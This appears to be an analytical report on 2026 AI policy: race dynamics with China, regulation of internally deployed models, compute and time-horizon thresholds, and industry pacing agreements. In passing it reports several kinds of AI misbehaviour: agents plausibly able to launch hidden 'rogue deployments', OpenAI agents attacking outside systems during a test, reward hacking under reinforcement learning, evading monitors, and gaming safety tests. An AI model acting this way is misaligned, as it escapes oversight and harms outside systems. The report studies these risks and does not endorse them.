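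On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover running restricted models abroad, but not using them from abroad through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The rules would let Beijing hold back a future model, but they would require far less secrecy than a nuclear weapons program does.

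American policy doesn't consistently look like racing either. The government has loosened its export controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

The public evidence therefore doesn't show a Chinese race to superintelligence, though it can't rule out a secret program. It also doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction that China would mobilize only after its leaders saw what AI could do. He expected the early automation of software engineering and rapidly growing AI revenue to help alert them. Both had happened by late 2026, so if he is right, signs of a much larger government effort should appear soon.

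### How a belief in a race can create one

A government's beliefs about its rival matter in a coordination game, where mistaken beliefs can start a race that neither side wanted, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, a government should race if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is below one in three. Suppose American officials put that chance at one half, so they hold back. Then companies and commentators persuade them that China is racing, and their estimate falls to one quarter. They start a crash program and cut off China's supply of chips. Chinese officials, who had no such program, now have good evidence that the United States is racing, so they start one. When the Americans discover it, they take it as confirmation that China was already racing.

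*Against Aschenbrenner* calls the story in Aschenbrenner's essays "performative" because, it argues, telling the story makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. The paper draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to eliminate threats to humanity in the 20th century because they treated those threats as matters of national security. The story can also discourage cooperation, since a government that considers a race inevitable has little reason to propose an alternative.

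Aschenbrenner could reply that China's leaders can learn how powerful AI is without reading American essays, by using the models and looking at the companies' revenue figures. If progress alone is enough to make China race, talking about it less won't prevent that. But Chinese officials would still have to judge what the United States intends, and a military crash program would alarm them more than companies selling coding assistants.

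A government can also help its rival make a dangerous technology safer. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States similarly share methods for keeping AI under control with China. This would protect Americans too, because a Chinese system would be less likely to escape control, and it would signal that the United States wanted to avoid a race.

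## Why regulation struggles to keep up

A national law could restrain all the developers in a country at once. But officials would have to know what developers are building, act before the situation changes and describe dangerous models in terms a court could apply. They would also have to be willing to slow down their own country's companies. By December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had laws on frontier AI, but none of the major bills in Congress had passed.

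### Models that never leave the company

Governments usually regulate a product when a company puts it on sale. But a model that does AI research is useful to its developer before any sale, and the developer may never sell it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how laws in California, New York and the EU, and one federal bill, treat such models. According to the paper, the version a company uses internally often has fewer safeguards than the public one and more permissions, such as the ability to change the company's code or launch training runs. The internal version also produces none of the user complaints, press coverage and outside research that alert regulators to problems with a public product.

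California's SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when its developer makes it available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish a report on a new model it uses only internally. But large developers must publish a description of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions.

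Neither law defines "extensively". If 200 researchers try out a new model for a month, the developer could call it testing and a regulator could call it use.

The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption would not cover a model that speeds up commercial AI development. They also think the Act covers a general-purpose model once its developer builds it into a system for internal use, though the boundaries remain untested. The EU's code of practice tells developers that sign it how to meet their obligations. They must assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, but they have to give regulators a detailed report only when they put the model on the market.

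| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on internal use | Quarterly, confidential | Quarterly, confidential | None on a fixed schedule |
| Detailed test results for internal models | Not required, only summaries | Not required, only summaries | Not required until the model is on the market |
| Who judges whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment or disclosure | The developer | The developer | The developer |
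| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Reports required even for unreleased models |

The third row matters most for a model that is always changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains a little every day and connects to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, but the company may not have had to report anything because it judged each change minor.

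The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but they would have to know which developer to ask. New York partly solves this problem by making large developers register every two years, though registration doesn't show the state what models they have.

AI developers can keep much of their progress hidden. Charts that Anthropic published on December 4, 2026 included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to the Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Outsiders learned this only because Anthropic chose to publish the charts, two weeks after OpenAI published similar data that included an unreleased model of its own.

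However, developers can give outsiders access to internal models without releasing them. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge. Regulators would want to know this, and METR found it without the companies having to publish all their trade secrets. METR depended on the companies' cooperation, but a law could require the same access. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

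### What could happen in 18 months

The most ambitious bill in Congress in late 2026 was the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It appears to be the bill outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, November 19, 2026).

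Chan and colleagues calculated that software progress could become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. The same growth equation and estimates can also be used to calculate the pace at other times.

| Months since full automation | Pace of software progress, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 times |
| 12 | 2.7 times |
| 15 | 4.8 times |
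| 17 | about 10 times |
| 18 | 19 times |

The formula gives an infinite pace at 19 months, so it must fail before then. The table's last rows are therefore less reliable than its first, but they show why a few months' delay could matter so much. Suppose Congress passed the draft on January 1, 2027, so that most of it took effect in July 2028. If AI research became fully automated in July 2027, the rules would start when progress was nearly three times as fast as it was at full automation. If full automation came in January 2027, the rules would start 18 months later, where the formula is breaking down.

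If experiments need more compute than developers have, or each generation of models takes months to train, progress may not accelerate this way, and 18 months would be an ordinary delay. Legislators can't count on experts to tell them in advance which case applies. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. METR estimated a factor of about two for Anthropic.

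The deadlines a law sets also become less useful as research speeds up. If research ran at ten times today's pace, developers would make as much progress between California's quarterly summaries as now takes two and a half years. In the 15 days allowed for reporting an incident, they would make as much as now takes five months.

Legislators can write laws that take effect quickly, though. California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill's two limits on the pace of research would begin on April 1, 2027, less than four months later. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

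One limit caps the share of its compute that a developer may spend on frontier research, including training, experiments and research agents. The other is a set waiting period after a developer last changes a model's weights. During that time, the developer could train, test and sell the model or use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research. Each round of retraining would restart the waiting period, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule through a series of small changes. Customers could also use a new model before it helped build its successor, giving outsiders a chance to find problems.

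The waiting period would put a lower limit on what Ord calls the generation time. A two-month wait would allow a developer at most six rounds of self-improvement a year in which each new model did research for the next. The cap on compute would also slow research, but because it is a percentage, a developer could still do more research by buying more chips, so the cap wouldn't remove the incentive to gather compute.

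In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, because he would have worried too much that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the situation is urgent enough to take that risk.

### Which models a law should cover

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. New York uses the same threshold. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

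*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that the company has clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning. These models therefore appear to fall below the American threshold, although many may be above the European one. A commenter in the thread points out that the claim covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

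A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold still has obligations under SB 53, but the rules for frontier models may not cover its smaller models. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway. The gap matters more for a developer that wants to disclose as little as possible.

Better software will widen the gap. If it cuts the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 15 months. At the 16- to 60-fold rate that MIRI estimated for matching existing capabilities, the same drop would take seven to ten months. A compute threshold chosen to cover only the most capable models would then miss models that are just as capable but need less compute.

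Legislators chose training compute because a developer can estimate it before training a model, and two people counting it will get roughly the same answer. A test of capability would be closer to what legislators care about but harder to apply. Writing for METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure".

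METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that AI could not yet take over all the work of a research organization. Such tests can also be expensive, because no program can grade the answers.

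Even for coding tasks, a model's exact time horizon is uncertain. METR has to estimate how long people would need, sometimes for tasks that nobody it tested could complete. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these estimates could shift a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If time horizons double every four months, a rule for models with a time horizon of at least one month, for example, could take effect almost five months too early or too late.

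In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Regulators can therefore measure the trend more reliably than the level, but they need several models, released over several months, to see whether the trend has sped up. A tenfold increase in the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

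No single measure solves these problems, but a law can use a crude one to decide which companies to examine and leave the harder judgments to people with access to the models. SB 27 would rely mainly on spending, applying to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. A leading developer with better software would stay above the spending threshold unless it cut its budget, and developers in a race tend to spend whatever they can raise. Spending also tracks how many automated researchers a company can afford to run, which matters more for an intelligence explosion than the size of any one training run. The rule would miss a small group that did something dangerous with cheap methods or downloaded weights.

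### Governments that want to win

Officials who could slow AI down may not want to, because they hope their own country's companies will win. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that President Trump had told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" need careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Yet his administration had already stopped an American developer from offering its best models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic returned them to the market on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's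 request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the government was in practice licensing models.

These events show that competition with China doesn't always stop a government from restraining its own developers, and that officials can act within days when they have the legal power. But these controls are a poor substitute for a law. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and a system that applies when a model is released does little about a model that does research inside the company. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the testing framework. Developers can't plan around unpublished requirements, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying them consistently.

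Developers also try to shape the rules, often citing rivals. OpenAI, for example, warned that copyright limits would hurt the United States in a race with China. Such warnings are sometimes right. A rule that delayed American developers by six months could erase their lead over the best Chinese open models, if the Chinese developers kept going. But a developer has reason to make the same argument about a rule that would delay it by only a week.

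Even a developer that asks for regulation may prefer a weak version. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, an existing proposal, and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim thinks business interests had won out over safety. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft doesn't prove Anthropic's motive, because Anthropic may also have been considering what Congress might pass.

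Lawmakers are divided over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national framework that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One national rule is simpler for companies than 50 state ones, but if it is weak, it also prevents a state such as California from doing more while Congress catches up.

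By December, according to Transformer, all three major proposals in Congress would have left stronger state laws in place. Each would have created a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They differed in how much they required of developers.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revised version) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
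| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Puts evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release has the weakness Kwon and Casper identified, because a developer can use a model for research without releasing it. Of the three, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating an intelligence explosion itself, but most of it would also start late.

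A developer that would like to slow down but fears losing its place to competitors should welcome a rule that also binds them. Some evidently feel this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among Chan's co-authors on a paper that asks governments to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion. Their support for the general idea doesn't mean their employers will accept a specific limit on next year's research.

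### Writing the rules before they are needed

Chan and colleagues argue that policymakers can't keep up with an intelligence explosion through the normal process, so they should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. These could include a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or a requirement to test research systems on computers with no outside connection. Governments could also arrange with data center operators to pause particular research jobs in an emergency.

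A rule like this needs a trigger, and the one in Anthropic's safety policy has already proved hard to apply. METR's main estimate of the company's speedup was a factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had reached the doubling named in its policy. This evidence would not have triggered a law that required regulators to prove a doubling, but it would have triggered one that took effect unless the developer could rule a doubling out.

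Who bears the burden of proof could therefore matter more than the legal threshold. Placing it on the regulator is risky when the developer holds most of the evidence. If the developer bears it instead, useful research could be slowed needlessly, but officials can lift an unnecessary limit, while they may not be able to undo the effects of one triggered too late. Developers would also have a reason to influence the measurements that decide whether the rules apply, for example by training models to do well on a safety test.

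### Common measurements and resident supervisors

Regulators can't use a trigger if every developer measures something different. Anthropic reported how much of its research AI completed with only high-level supervision, while OpenAI compared its agents' working time with its staff's. The two figures can't be compared to tell which company had automated more. Chan and colleagues propose that developers give governments and outside auditors standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and who decides to give internal systems more freedom.

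The reports would also cover how each company divides its research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists need this information to estimate r and to learn whether a shortage of compute would stop an explosion. Much of the information would also help competitors, so the reports would have to be confidential. Kwon and Casper suggest asking for the underlying test data as well as summaries, because a regulator who sees only a summary cannot check what the company left out.

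A supervisor inside the company could check more than what appears in a report. Chan and colleagues cite the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as examples to follow. Bank examiners can look at confidential records throughout the year and raise problems privately. At an AI company, an examiner could see that a model assessed in January had gained new tools in February, without waiting for the next quarterly summary. Some developers have voluntarily begun to give outside evaluators similar access.

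Access alone may not be enough. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that Fed supervisors had identified problems but not acted forcefully or quickly enough. A supervisor of AI developers would need the authority to stop a particular use of a model and enough technical knowledge to know when to do so. It would also have to hire from the small group of people with that knowledge, whom frontier developers pay very well.

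Chan and colleagues think the strictest requirements should apply to companies that either lead in automated AI research or exceed a meaningful level of capability. If the rules covered only the leader, a follower could overtake it without having to follow them. A fixed level of capability would cover both, but would also cover more companies as the technology spread.

### The danger of a favored company

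A government that can slow one developer can also help its rivals. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow research at every company except one it favors. If a small lead becomes much larger during an intelligence explosion, delaying one company by a few weeks could decide which developer ends up ahead. The favored company might then depend on officials for its position, while the officials would have privileged access to the most powerful AI, and no strong competitor could check either of them.

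Anthropic lost 19 days of sales from its two best models in June 2026, and competitors may have gained customers. This doesn't show that officials meant to favor anyone, especially since OpenAI also had to hold back a release. But without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the officials can easily show whether it was treated worse than its rivals.

Public criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make favoritism harder. A fixed rule can still help some companies more than others. Under SB 27's cap on research compute, a developer with twice the chips could still do twice the research, and the bill's $1 billion threshold would exempt a developer that spent $900 million. But anyone can read those numbers and object to them before the bill becomes law.

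## How rivals could agree to slow down, and what happened in 2026

Until a law binds all of them, competing developers can slow down together only by agreement. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American companies said publicly that they wanted a slower pace. By early December the companies had admitted some outside evaluators and published some private measurements, but they had not agreed on a limit.

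### What an agreement needs

To slow down together, the companies first need a shared measure of pace. A promise to "go slower" means little if one company measures pace by new models and another by chips. They also need a way to check what each does in private, and someone to penalize cheating. The agreement must be legal, and it must deal with rivals who never signed it.

Better checks allow a smaller penalty to deter cheating. In the first RAND example, a country got a payoff of 6 if both sides were careful and 7 if it alone accelerated, so cheating gained it 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, a penalty worth more than 2 is enough to deter it. If they catch a tenth, the penalty must be more than 10. Companies might not accept such a severe penalty, or might not believe that anyone would impose it.

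### Why "we will if they will" can fail

A company that is afraid of stopping alone can promise to stop if its rivals do. But if two companies both make this promise, both can carry on without breaking it, because each is waiting for the other to stop. To end the wait, one company has to stop first, or they have to agree on a date to stop together.

More companies make the problem worse. Suppose five companies all want to hold back, and each thinks that any given rival is 90% likely to do so. If these chances are independent, the probability that all four rivals hold back is 0.9^4, or about 66%. In the second RAND example, a country should hold back only if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival will. The companies' 66% is just below that threshold, so if they face similar payoffs and one racer is enough to spoil the agreement, all five will race.

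Mistakes can also end an agreement that everyone is keeping. Suppose a company checks four rivals every month, and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly indicating that the rival has cheated. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 38%. If the company has promised to speed up again at the first violation, it may well restart the race by accident. A trusted referee who investigates before anyone reacts would help, as would a mild first response.

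### From June to September

In June 2026, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development so that society and safety research could catch up. The company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would help build the systems needed for a credible slowdown, according to the passage reposted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic would pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

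In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The statement didn't call for a slowdown. It said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together didn't exist yet.

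The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google's vice president for AI safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public list of names can raise each company's estimate of how likely the others are to cooperate. In the example of the five companies, a low estimate is the only obstacle to cooperation. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

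Amodei went further in his September 12 essay. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how more capable ones might go wrong. Two things had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during a test. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

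His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

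Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, Elon Musk had written "Dario is right", Sam Altman had agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk's support was the most surprising because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

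The endorsements may have raised everyone's confidence that the others would cooperate. But the four men had endorsed only a general direction, and the essay set no numerical limit on speed, so a company couldn't check whether its rivals were complying.

### The White House and antitrust law

David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation in their own favor. Each company could legally have slowed down on its own, but doing it together was legally riskier.

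American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among rivals to hold back better products can look much like an agreement to raise prices by restricting supply. In 1969, the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies that agreed to slow down would argue that they were delaying a dangerous technology rather than a remedy like pollution controls, but they couldn't be sure a court would accept the distinction.

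Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. But the Trump administration refused to grant an antitrust exemption, and the pacing effort also faced an antitrust suit. Even a promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute would have left states and private plaintiffs free to sue, so companies that want firm protection generally need a statute.

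Antitrust law therefore pushes companies toward conditional statements of intent. A company can publish its own limit and hope that others copy it, but if it negotiates the same limit with a rival, it creates evidence for a lawsuit. A law imposing the limit would remove this problem, so companies have a reason to ask for regulation even if they trust each other.

The administration preferred self-regulation. On September 29 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, a separate internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

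None of these four layers limits how fast a company may advance. The accord created no legal requirements either, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as a success. The accord did give the companies a forum endorsed by the government, and Altman later said that discussing a shared measure of progress could advance its goals. Discussing such a measure is probably safer legally than meeting privately about release dates, but the endorsement of safety standards does not give the companies a legal exemption.

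### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first step needed no agreement with competitors, and Anthropic carried it out within five weeks. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working in its offices. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can, however, require narrow redactions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company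 they assess. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

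The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic were a serious problem for readers who wanted to know why AI progress had sped up, but they would matter less for enforcing a limit. Rivals mainly need to know whether a company stayed below the agreed threshold, and an evaluator can report that while revealing little about the company's methods. Delayed reporting could do more harm, because if rivals learn of a violation three months late, they have held back for three months while the violator pulled ahead.

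Evaluators also need access to the information that an agreement depends on. An agreement to limit the share of compute used for research would depend on knowing how each company divides its compute, which is the part that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

These arrangements are progress on verification that would have been hard to imagine a year earlier. But the evaluators have no common limit to verify and can't penalize a company that goes too fast. The companies also invited them in, and could presumably choose not to invite them again.

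### The models that came out afterwards

The companies kept releasing stronger models after September. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to the *Epoch Brief* of November 11. That was five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3. At the earlier trend of about 14 points a year, the record would have risen by only two and a half points between the two releases. Later in November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

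Two record scores are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign of a slowdown. They also don't show that the companies were insincere. Training and testing a model can take months, so much of the work on these models was probably done before Amodei's essay. Amodei had also said that training would continue. Without the essay, the models might have come out sooner or with weaker safeguards. To find out, an outsider would need to know what each company had planned in August and how the company then changed those plans.

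On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Their essay named no outside verifier. A pause that rivals can't confirm may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives a competitor with a conditional promise little reason to pause as well.

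### A limit based on pretraining loss

The companies still had no common measure of pace. On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one.

At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over a test text not seen in training, so better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

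OpenAI measures loss on some of its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.1 and 2.

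Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities emerge mainly because models get better at compressing text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. If so, loss tracks the most important kind of progress, whether people or AI systems do the research. He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers could then move on to the next limit. Pachocki wants to combine loss with other measurements but did not list them all.

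He admits he doesn't know which capabilities will appear in the next range. A limit on loss is therefore a precaution against unknown abilities, and its exact level would be somewhat arbitrary. Developers can at least measure the loss early, before reinforcement learning turns the pretrained model into a finished product.

Publishing the figures put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic responded twelve days later with its own loss curve, though no contract required this. An exchange like this can lead two rivals to start acting on conditional promises, but a developer gives up far less by publishing a loss curve than by surrendering a three-month lead.

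#### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's proposal but pointed out that each company measures loss on its own code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), two companies can compare how quickly their loss curves fall, but not the loss values.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and splitting the same text into more tokens makes each one easier to predict. Suppose a model's total −ln p for a passage is 100. If the passage is divided into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 1.00. With 130 tokens it is 0.77, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than they are.

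These problems have technical solutions. An outside tester could prepare one secret test text and divide each model's total loss on it by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on how the model splits text into tokens. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could easily create a shared test set. The tester would have to keep the text out of every company's training data and replace it from time to time.

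#### Progress that loss misses

Kaplan's main objection, that loss doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, is harder to address. His figures for OpenAI's models, which oaoage collected, use Anthropic's own capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
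| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o1 and o3. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Anthropic found the same pattern in its Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

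Loss can fail to reflect several years of progress this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz also relays Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says it used little test data.

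A limit on loss could also lead companies to put more compute into reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, because they couldn't improve the first. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, so a model can learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Nobody can yet predict reliably when this will happen. Research on the subject still relies mostly on qualitative arguments, so Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a joint project with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a way to measure which training pressures make unwanted traits more common.

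Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his measure. The dispute is partly about what the "other measurements" should be. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measurements would cover more of the danger, but METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard the speedup is to measure.

#### Gaming the limit and saving up progress

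A company could also make its model look less capable than it is by raising the model's loss. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, imagine a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite. Measured by its loss, the model would be far from the limit.

An auditor would spot this trick immediately. Subtler changes, such as an unusual way of dividing text into tokens or a training task other than predicting the next token, are harder to judge, and a company might even have a legitimate reason for them. Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model briefly to bring out any abilities the company has hidden. Kaplan thinks regulatory scrutiny might deter gaming, according to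 The Rupture Brief.

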